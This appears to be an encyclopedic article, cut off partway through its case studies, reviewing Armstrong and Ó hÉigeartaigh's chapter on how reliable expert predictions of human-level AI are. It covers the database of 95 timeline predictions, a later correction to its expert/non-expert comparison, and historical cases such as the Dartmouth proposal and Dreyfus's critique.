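# "Who Knows Anything about Anything about AI?": Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the reliability of AI experts' predictions

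## The chapter and its reasons to expect poor predictions from experts

"Who Knows Anything about Anything about AI?" is a book chapter by Stuart Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh about how much to trust experts' predictions about the future of artificial intelligence. Its main example is predictions of when human-level AI, a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's, will arrive. Both worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where they studied major risks facing humanity. The chapter is the third of twenty-one in Blackford and Broderick's *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), a collection on machine minds and "uploading", or transferring a human mind to a computer.

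The chapter is about fifteen pages long and has a short introduction, a taxonomy of predictions, a part headed "(Un)reliable experts", an analysis of predicted dates, a set of case studies, and a conclusion about the limits of what anyone can know. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews called the analysis both quantitative and qualitative. In an introduction to the book, Blackford summarised the findings by saying that would-be prophets of AI have had little success and that experts have done hardly better than non-experts, a comparison that later needed correcting. The chapter advises forecasters to use clearer models, make testable predictions, and be less confident.

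The chapter is one of several closely related works. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) argued on theoretical grounds against trusting experts' dates for AI, then checked the argument against 95 of those dates. Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) restated the argument and added studies of five well-known predictions. These two papers give the fullest version of the theoretical argument. In *Introduction to the Technological Singularity*, which opens another collection, Armstrong (2017) reached the same verdict on the experts' record. He added that uncertainty does not justify inaction, because confidence that AI will be safe also goes far beyond the evidence.

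### Kinds of prediction, and ways of arriving at them

Armstrong and colleagues treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, since anyone who believes it must expect some futures and rule out others. They sort these statements into four types. Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, as when Alan Turing estimated in 1950 how well machines would do by 2000 at passing for human in conversation. Below, "timeline prediction" means one that dates human-level AI itself. Scenarios are conditional, such as the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 argument that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are a narrower kind of conditional, which says that whoever carries out the plan will succeed. An example is Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 proposal to build an AI by scanning a human brain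 and simulating it on a computer. The last type, "issues and metastatements", covers obstacles and general claims about the field, such as David Deutsch's view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology.

The reliability of a prediction depends more on the forecaster's method than on the type of prediction. The two papers distinguish six methods. A causal model predicts an outcome from its causes. For example, a physicist who knows the momentum and energy of a system can calculate where it will end up, and would get a different answer if those starting facts were different. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The outside view groups a case with similar ones and assumes that it will follow their pattern.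 Ray Kurzweil, for instance, saw exponential growth in hard drives, network capacity and other parts of computing, placed AI in the same group, and inferred that AI would grow exponentially too. The weakest part of such arguments is the grouping, which forecasters seldom defend.

The fourth method is philosophical argument. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a statement, constructible in any formal system that contains arithmetic, to the effect that the system cannot prove that statement). The fifth is expert authority, where the forecaster offers little beyond a judgement. Armstrong and Sotala give two examples of dates based only on the predictor's feelings, one of them from an unpublished manuscript that Armstrong wrote in 2007. The sixth is non-expert authority, where the judgement comes from a journalist,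 a chief executive or a physicist speaking outside physics. Armstrong and Sotala see no reason to think such people better than anyone else on AI, however distinguished they are in their own work.

Actual predictions mix these methods, and they often rely on expert authority even when they appear to use another method. For example, a researcher might name a level of computing power at which human-level AI will arrive, then use Moore's law to estimate when computers will reach it. Even if the trend holds, the claim that this much computing power is enough still comes from the researcher's own judgement, and the date is no more reliable than that claim.

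Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore put much of their effort into analyzing predictions. They first look for a version that evidence could refute. From Lucas's argument they extract the weaker claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs, which Lucas might well have rejected but which someone could at least check. They then look for the hidden assumption. In Lucas's case, it is that a real program on a real computer resembles a logically omniscient formal system more than it resembles a human being. Humans cope with being inconsistent, and perhaps programs can too. These steps usually leave a prediction that rules out less than the original seemed to but is more likely to be true.

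### When expert judgement works

Ideally, experiments would settle the matter and nobody would need to rely on judgement. But timeline predictions concern a machine that nobody has built and for which no detailed plans exist, so the usual cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test can hardly begin. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that a prediction about AI deserves less credence than one in the social sciences, where researchers can at least repeat some experiments, but Armstrong and Sotala concede that this is "somewhat over-harsh". Some forecasters make interim predictions that others can check, but anyone who wants a date mostly has to rely on expert judgement.

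Psychologists have studied the quality of expert judgement in other fields. Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh draw on James Shanteau's 1992 work on expert competence and a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The main result they take from this literature is that the quality of an expert's judgement depends mainly on the nature of the task. Feedback is especially important. Experts can become very good if they learn quickly whether they were right, but their performance drops steeply when the answer comes late or never, or when the environment gives misleading signals.

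Shanteau listed the task characteristics associated with good and poor expert performance, and both papers reproduce his list. It appears in the first two columns below ("stimuli" are whatever the expert has to judge). The third column applies each row to predicting when human-level AI will arrive, as the field stood in 2012. Armstrong and Sotala comment directly on only some of the rows, chiefly those on errors, feedback, decomposition, and whether the expert is judging things or behaviour. The other entries in the third column extend their reasoning to the remaining rows.

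| Good performance | Poor performance | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Dynamic (changeable) stimuli | Poor: hardware, methods and funding keep changing |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | Unclear: the machine is a thing, but its date depends on what people do |
| Experts agree on stimuli | Experts disagree on stimuli | Poor: they differ over which evidence matters |
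| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Poor, unless steady work alone is enough |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | Good: nobody demands the exact year |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Poor: the first such machine arrives only once |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Poor: the answer may come decades later |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Mostly poor: there is no machine to examine |
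| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | Mixed: forecasters can break it up, but many do not |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Poor: there is little beyond trend lines |

Only the row on expected errors clearly favours the forecaster. Armstrong and Sotala say that people expect errors in this kind of prediction and allow for them, but that the task is otherwise "singularly difficult".

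Counting the rows makes the case against expert predictions look stronger than it is. Uniqueness, missing feedback and reliance on subjective analysis are closer to one serious problem than to three, because all of them arise from the fact that human-level AI does not exist yet. Shanteau also doesn't weight the items on the list. The argument rests on the lack of feedback, and would hold even if several of the other rows came out differently.

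AI researchers can be good at AI research and still predict timelines poorly. Someone who writes a program finds out within days whether it works, and can build skill from that feedback. The same person may publish a date for human-level AI only once or twice in a career and retire before anyone can check it. Skill at programming need not transfer to forecasting, which is why Armstrong and Sotala could conclude that there seems to be no such thing as an "AI expert" for timelines. Without feedback, an expert's date may be too early or too late, so the argument implies only that other people should attach more uncertainty to it than the expert does.

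### Disagreement, and the preference for models

A second argument does not rely on psychology. People defer to experts because they suppose that experts have gained insight from training and experience. Armstrong and Sotala reason that if others with the same training and experience have reached the opposite conclusion, the insight cannot have come from that training and experience, and outsiders should discount it. A lone dissenter may have made a mistake, but that explanation is not available when large groups of experts are on each side.

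Suppose one expert predicts that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 and another predicts 2080. No matter when it arrives, their errors will add up to at least fifty years, so their average error will be at least twenty-five years.

As stated, however, the argument is too strong. Two doctors can disagree about a diagnosis while both know far more than the patient, and experts who are individually unreliable may still do better as a group if their errors partly cancel. Disagreement implies a minimum average error among the individuals, but it does not show that their training contributed nothing. The 2014 version is more careful. In it, Armstrong and colleagues say that a non-expert should not confidently reject expert judgement out of hand. The difficulty, they say, is in choosing between experts, and nobody has shown any reliable skill at that. The choice is harder when experts from different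 disciplines disagree, because someone must also decide which discipline is the relevant one.

Some objective signs of an expert's reliability can help, such as a good track record and a willingness to make unambiguous predictions. Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh add a close connection with empirical knowledge and a lack of theoretical rigidity, both taken from Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasting. But an outsider who rates experts on such qualities is forming a subjective impression of someone else's subjective judgement. The authors conclude that in most cases of strong disagreement, there is no way to tell who is right.

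To get around this problem, Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that experts spell out what matters, turn it into a model, and let the model produce the prediction. Research by Grove and others, published in 2000, found that simple algorithmic models often predict better than experts, even when the experts supplied the criteria. Using this method for AI moves a forecaster some way towards the side of Shanteau's list where experts perform well. Breaking the question into parts may reveal a few for which data or feedback exist, and it lets critics challenge a particular assumption instead of only the person. Armstrong and colleagues therefore say that the best predictions probably come from well-decomposed models. Experts can work this way, and some did, but Armstrong and Sotala were surprised at how many did not.

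A clear model can still be wrong, but readers can at least examine a causal model's assumptions. For non-causal models, Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh devised a "counterfactual resiliency check", which asks whether the model would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They tried it on Hanson's model of human history, in which a series of revolutions (in brain size, hunting, farming and industry) forms a pattern that predicts the date and speed of the next. The industrial revolution could quite possibly have started earlier, among the ancient Greeks, or later, if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. Anyone who accepts the model must therefore hold that such accidents hardly matter or admit that the dates are partly luck. Moore's law did better, since it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. The authors say the check may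 refute the model, but it may instead refute an accepted belief about history or expose an unstated assumption. They present it as a way to find where people disagree, not to rule models out. That use is safer because the result depends on which alternative histories the person applying the check finds plausible.

### Grind and insight

How well anyone can predict a date also depends on the kind of work that remains. Armstrong and his co-authors call progress "grind" when labour and money reliably produce it, and contrast it with progress that needs "insight", a new and unexpected idea. The two differ only in degree. People predict grind fairly well. Managers often estimate the length of a project with some accuracy when they are not directly involved in it, and even video games, which take a lot of creative work, tend to come out reasonably close to the announced date. Moore's law is the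 extreme case, in which the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady curve.

Many timeline predictions treat human-level AI as grind. They assume that AI will follow once computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this argument works only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is necessary, which forecasters often fail to do. They thought that proponents of simulating a scanned brain were among the few to make this case convincingly. The fact that grind is easier to predict is no reason to believe that AI requires only grind.

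Their example of a problem that depends on insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 (both papers misdate it to 1885) that tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value. Mathematicians had no clear way to estimate when a proof would come, and they seldom tried. The arrival of human-level AI could be even harder to predict, because the Riemann hypothesis is at least clearly stated and lacks only a proof, whereas nobody knows which insights AI requires. Prediction would be somewhat easier if any one of several possible insights were enough, but a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming so.

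The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found one with the help of the company's model Claude (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026). He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

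The episode tests whether people can foresee an insight, and it mostly supports Armstrong and his co-authors. In August 2026 Howlett had reported, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, though it had made significant progress on a related problem. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, called the November announcement a "huge surprise", even though it came six weeks after OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated solutions to open problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week earlier forecasters still put the proof at 2035. Yudkowsky does not say there which forecast he means, and a central estimate of 2035 may have come with a range wide enough to include 2026, so his remark is weak evidence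 of a blunder and better evidence that nobody had a usable warning.

Armstrong and Sotala's own suggestion about the date, that the age of the hypothesis made an imminent proof unlikely, fared no better. Their reasoning was the outside view in its simplest form. If we treat 2012 as a random moment in the life of a problem that was then 153 years old, the chance of a solution within the next 14 years is 14/(153 + 14), or about 8%, which is low but not negligible. The calculation uses only the problem's age and leaves out any change in the tools available to mathematicians, which turned out to be what mattered.

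It is harder to say whether the proof came from insight or grind. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalls starting in an easier setting and steering the search towards another where two ideas could be combined, and says that Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end of the argument. That sounds like insight. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises coverage in *Quanta Magazine* and describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with the model, which sounds much like grind. If companies can buy searches of this kind, some insights may come to depend on computing power and persistence, and so become easier to forecast. Establishing that would take a count of comparable searches, including the ones that failed, rather than one success.

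The search also had an exact statement of its goal and a mechanical test for whether a proof had reached it, both of which work on human-level AI lacks. So the proof is a poor guide to how soon researchers will find insights that nobody can yet describe. But it does affect how to read the original comparison. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that timeline predictions need much larger error bars if building human-level AI is as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis. Larger error bars extend towards earlier dates as well as later ones, and the proof arrived nine years earlier than the forecast that Yudkowsky mentioned.

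## The database of 95 predictions and the error in its comparison of experts with non-experts

If the argument from psychology is right, experts' dates for human-level AI should disagree widely and be no better than other people's. Armstrong and Sotala checked this against a collection of real predictions. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) paid for the work. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Some were philosophical claims with no date, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies, but 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

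### How Armstrong turned statements into dates

Few of the predictors named both a year and a probability. To make the 95 predictions comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single date, which he called a median estimate. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. If the predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. Some people had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one. He left their dates unchanged because there were few predictions of either kind, in about equal numbers.

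Vague wording was harder to interpret. "Within thirty years" may be a range, with its midpoint fifteen years ahead, or an end date. Armstrong read extracts from the original texts to decide, and in *AI timeline predictions* (2012), his first report on the data, he called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary". A few days later he released the list in *AI timeline prediction data*, along with a copy that left out his estimates, and encouraged readers to make their own estimates. The list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he had counted as a non-expert's and no longer believed.

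The research group AI Impacts later recoded the list. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that two people who say AI will come "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but Armstrong's rules could put them fifty years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. This gave a median of 2037, against 2030 under Armstrong's rules, so his judgement calls probably shifted the median by only a few years. The group also cut the list from 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, so the original list contained fewer than 95 independent opinions.

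### What the dates showed

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, but this division later proved faulty. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven were after 2100. Without those seven, Armstrong and colleagues calculated a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years for all the predictions, 26 for the experts' and 27 for the non-experts'.

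These figures are only a rough guide to how much people disagreed. Dropping the latest dates makes the spread smaller. If the figures refer to calendar dates, as they seem to, pooling sixty years of predictions makes the spread larger, because someone writing in 1960 and someone writing in 2010 will name dates fifty years apart even if both expect AI in twenty years.

Armstrong and Sotala also measured how far ahead each predictor had looked. Twenty-one of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything, and that recent forecasters might well be repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

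The band of 16 to 25 years came from the data. Armstrong had started with the stereotype that any new technology is 20 to 30 years away, found that it did not quite fit, and noticed that 15 to 25 years did. A cluster found this way is less impressive than one specified beforehand, because almost any set of predictions will have a most popular decade.

The same data gave little support to a well-known explanation for bad forecasts, the "Maes-Garreau law". Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala had 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They did not work out how many would fall there by chance, so a weak tendency remains possible.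 But if people did predict AI for the end of their lives, younger predictors would expect a longer wait, and AI Impacts found practically no correlation between age and the length of the predicted wait (r = −0.017).

### The misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported the mistake in May 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the published data had no column for who was an expert. The data recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and one of the eight possible answers was "expert authority". That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper, and Sotala thought that someone must have confused the two. Armstrong had evidently understood the label as a judgement of expertise, because he said in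 a 2012 talk that it distinguished "people who know what they're talking about" from writers and journalists.

Grace took "expert authority" to cover both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. The other 33 predictions were also mixed, coming from non-experts and from experts who had offered a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups. The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel counted as non-experts, and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert.

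Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful entries among the 95, though another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. The labels were therefore related to real expertise. But mixing two groups makes them look more alike than they are, which may have contributed to the paper's finding that experts and non-experts made similar predictions.

Grace did not have time to redo the analysis, so Armstrong supplied a replacement, which she published with the correction. The replacement divides the predictors into four groups: AGI researchers (people working on "artificial general intelligence", a newer name for human-level AI), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else.

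| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought that every group except the "others" tended to favour 10 to 25 years. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, and each of these sizes differs by at most one from the count that AI Impacts gives. If those sizes are right, the 13% for "others" is a single prediction.

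The same group sizes allow a rough repeat of the original comparison. The two groups of researchers together made 13 of their 35 predictions (37%) for 10 to 25 years ahead, and the futurists and others made 8 of their 23 (35%). These shares are similar, as in the original result, but they average over groups that differ a great deal, so whether experts differ from non-experts depends heavily on who counts as an expert. AGI researchers chose the 10-to-25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers did. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

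A difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions would not show that one group knew more. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* notes that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. An AGI researcher may have chosen the career because they already expected AGI early, so their prediction may owe nothing to what they learned in it. Similar predictions would not show that experts know nothing, either, because non-experts may have taken their dates from experts. In an online discussion of *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, one participant remembered seeing many non-experts do so, while another had the impression that predictors rarely referred to each other.

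Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter came out two years before the correction, and it almost certainly repeats the faulty comparison. In their article of the same year, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that there was "no evidence" that expert predictions differ from those of non-experts. Blackford's summary of the chapter in Blackford and Broderick's collection also suggests that it repeats the comparison. His phrase "scant difference in success rates" would have been an overstatement even if the groups had been sound, because there were no success rates to compare. Every prediction whose date had passed had failed, and the rest were for dates still in the future. The claim about experts and non-experts also remained in the abstract of Armstrong and Sotala's paper when Springer reprinted it in 2015.

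### Which predictions get into the data

The finding that failed predictions resemble the rest does not depend on the misread column, but it has another problem. A prediction made in 2000 could have failed by 2012 only if it said AI would arrive in less than twelve years, so failed predictions are disproportionately short-term.

Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2011, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, as have the ten- and twenty-year predictions from 1990 and the ten-year predictions from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses a similar example to show that Armstrong and Sotala drew the wrong conclusion. If people had kept making the same kinds of prediction, the failed predictions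 should have tended to have shorter timelines than the full set. A close match between the two would suggest that people had made fewer long predictions in recent years than before. With only fifteen failures, though, a match judged by eye is weak evidence for any conclusion.

AI Impacts also compared old and new predictions directly, which avoids this problem. Predictions from before and after 2000 were very similar, and the largest gap between them, about 15 percentage points, could easily be chance. But all six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait for AI than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time (one half to the sixth power). This fits the impression that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving took from histories of the field and reported in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, that some of the earliest AI researchers,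 though not all, thought building AI might take only a couple of decades. So Armstrong and Sotala were roughly right that the predicted wait had stayed the same, except in the early years. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, which left little time for a change to appear.

The early optimism may be partly due to what the list leaves out. As Armstrong pointed out in *AI timeline predictions*, many people in the early days of computing said that AI was impossible. They gave no date, so they are missing from the 95 predictions. Later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two", so the list includes them.

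People who publish a date may also differ from colleagues who never do. The best early evidence is a 1972 poll reported by the computer scientist Donald Michie. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Of the 63 who estimated when computers would reach adult human level, none said five years, one said ten, 16 said twenty, 20 said fifty, and 26 said more than fifty.

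In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), which Armstrong posted on Sotala's behalf, the two sorted the database's predictions into the same categories and found that Michie's respondents were clearly more pessimistic. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that the database had only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so the poll covered several times as many people as the rest of the early record. The poll appears in the database as a single prediction, and apparently appears again by accident, from a second source. If early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, much of it may be due to a few people who spoke in public.

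Little is known about how the poll was run, and respondents seem to have had no option between twenty and fifty years, so anyone who expected thirty-five had to round up or down. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, which was also too early.

Later surveys give some support to the same idea. AI Impacts compared seven of them with public statements by similar kinds of people. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The typical difference was around a decade. Someone who expects AI soon has more reason to announce it than someone who expects it in a hundred years. The database is therefore better evidence of what people say in public than of what the field believes.

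### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation for the cluster of predictions at about twenty years. A predictor who names such a date gets credit for working on something important and retires before anyone can show the date was wrong. But an honest and consistent forecaster could also say "twenty years" decade after decade.

Suppose that a forecaster gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, provided that it has not arrived already. The chance that it still has not arrived after n years is 0.966ⁿ. The forecaster's median date is the point at which this chance falls to one half:

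0.966ⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.966 ≈ 20 years.

In 1970 the forecaster therefore gives 1990 as the median date. If 1990 comes without AI, the yearly chance is still 3.4%, so the same calculation gives 2010, and after that 2030. A median is a date with even odds, so by the forecaster's own reckoning there was a one in two chance that 1990 would pass without AI, and a one in four chance that 2010 would too. To an outsider, though, the forecaster looks like someone who keeps being wrong and never learns.

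The fifteen failures are much weaker evidence of bad judgement than fifteen wrong forecasts about different things would be. Armstrong coded the predictions as medians where he could, and even a perfect forecaster's median date passes before the event happens half the time. The failures were also not independent, because all the predictions were about the same event. If AI takes longer than expected, everyone who named an early date is wrong together.

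The example assumes that the forecaster is certain of the 3.4%. A less certain forecaster should lower the estimate as years pass without AI. For instance, a forecaster might think the yearly chance is equally likely to be 5% or 1%, which makes the chance for the first year 3%. The probability of twenty years passing without AI is 36% if the higher figure is right and 82% if the lower one is. After those twenty years, the forecaster should give the lower figure a probability of about 70%, which reduces the chance for the next year to about 2.2%. The median date should then be more than twenty years later than it was at the start, unless progress in the field has given the forecaster a reason to raise the odds again.

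AI Impacts took a similar middle position. Predictions that stay the same for decades are some evidence that people are ignoring events, but weaker evidence than they seem, because some reasonable forecasts would also stay the same. Telling the two apart would require following the same forecasters for many years to see whether they changed their odds in response to events, but the database consists mostly of isolated statements by different people.

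## Five famous predictions examined one by one

The database records dates but little of the reasoning behind them, so Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh also studied individual predictions. Neither the chapter's table of contents nor Blackford's introduction to the book names the cases, but an article Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Sotala the same year covers five: the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field; Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research; John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument; the predictions Ray Kurzweil made in 1999; and Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives".

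### Judging a prediction by what people knew at the time

Armstrong and colleagues try to set aside later events and ask how credible each prediction would have looked when it appeared, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious and often misremember their own predictions as correct. They judge only the original text, since authors tend to reinterpret their predictions afterwards. They then extract a claim that evidence could refute and look for unstated assumptions, as they do with Lucas's argument about Gödel sentences.

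For predictions that extend a trend, they add the counterfactual resiliency check, which Armstrong introduced in a 2012 blog post, *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*. According to the post, a model fails if some plausible alternative history changes the trends (and so the prediction) but not the outcome, or changes the outcome but not the trends.

In Armstrong's toy example, a person claims that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther's 95 theses of 1517. Huge asteroids landing in the English Channel would have prevented that dominance without affecting Luther. The person would no doubt reply that the claim assumed no asteroids, and that the theses mattered only because Europe had printing presses and a literate public. Armstrong welcomes that reply because it reveals the model's unstated conditions.

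One reader of the post objected that moving the industrial revolution back two thousand years would change Hanson's forecast by perhaps a decade, well within its margin of error. Another objection was that Moore's law had about 25 data points behind it and Hanson's model only four, so the check might measure little more than the amount of data. According to LessWrong's *counterfactual resiliency*, a short summary of the idea, a model that fails the check "must be flawed". That is too strong, because a runner's pace over ten miles is a good guide to the eleventh even though an injury could easily have spoiled the prediction.

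### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer working on AI at Dartmouth College. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in one summer. They started from the conjecture that, in principle, people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

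Few forecasters have been better qualified. Rochester had designed the IBM 701, an early mass-produced computer, and Shannon had founded information theory. Minsky had worked extensively with neural networks, and McCarthy had studied the mathematics of thought. Their proposal was also careful: they divided intelligence into separate problems, saw that a machine could not simply search every possibility, and sketched simple models of some of the difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that in 1955 the proposal's forecast would have seemed the most reliable available.

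Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh suspect that the organisers were relying on an unstated outside view. The organisers had repeatedly taken a complex problem, built a simple model of it, and improved the model until they had a useful insight or a working machine. Intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people, so nobody had much reason to think that understanding English, which any child can do, would be harder.

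A sceptic in 1955 could still have found reasons for doubt. The early successes might have come from the easiest problems. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected intelligence from such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. Shanteau's list of task characteristics, had it existed, would have been another reason for doubt, because the organisers had plenty of feedback from building computers and none from building minds. Armstrong and his co-authors present the case as a surprise, but it fits their argument that the task matters more than the person.

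In 2014 Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the proposal's predictions "very wrong" and wrote that nobody had yet completed any of the tasks. "Very wrong" is a little harsh, because the organisers had promised only an advance. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to the conference a program that could prove theorems in logic, and a generous reader might count that as an advance. But the organisers clearly underestimated how much work remained.

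The second judgement is out of date. AI models now converse, translate and write programs, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude is an extreme example of a machine helping to solve a problem once reserved for humans. Self-improvement is the least complete of the four goals, because people still direct the work of building new AI systems, though AI does a growing share of it.

This success does not confirm the conjecture about precise description, because nobody wrote down exactly how language works. Engineers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and the networks acquired the ability in a form that researchers still only partly understand. The main lesson Armstrong and colleagues drew from Dartmouth was that familiar words such as "culture" hide great complexity, which makes them a poor guide to how hard a programming task will be. That still seems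 right, although training let engineers avoid most of the programming.

### Dreyfus and Searle on machines that manipulate symbols

Dreyfus was a philosopher with no evident expertise in AI when he wrote "Alchemy and AI" for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He described a cycle in which researchers had an early success, made grand claims, ran into unexpected difficulties and were disappointed. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way. He also argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, and that people recognise objects by unconscious processes and rely heavily on context. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient" and say that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons.

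In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus (1998) later illustrated his point with a story in which Janet wants to give Jack a kite, but Jack already has one and will make her take "it" back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite. A programmer could add a rule that people do not want two of the same thing, but the rule fails for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and those exceptions have their own exceptions.

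Current language models handle sentences like this easily without being given the rule. Dreyfus was right that lists of rules would not be enough, but wrong about what digital computers could do by other means. In 1965 he wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that the long-term hope lay in "non-digital automata". Armstrong and colleagues judged this overconfident in 2014, when computers could beat every human at chess, win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and translate most passages understandably. Progress since then has made his claim about limits look much weaker, but has strengthened his case against the methods of 1965.

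Even Dreyfus's record on chess is mixed. He was right that good chess computers were a long way off, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that the program MacHack had beaten him. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, attacked his competence and accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. That is a fair description of how Dreyfus inferred supposed limits from real obstacles.

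Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable person in 1965 would have found Dreyfus implausible because he contradicted the experts and relied mainly on his own judgement. It counted in his favour that he knew the research well and made claims others could at least partly check. Armstrong and colleagues think computer scientists should have admitted that he might be right and watched to see whether the cycle continued.

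His tone did not help. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, argues that productive criticism has to begin by entering the opponent's world, and that the sharpest criticism usually comes from inside a research team. AI had some critics of that kind, including the mathematician Richard Bellman, who had expressed doubts in 1958. People in the 1960s could therefore find doubts about AI among the experts as well as from one philosopher.

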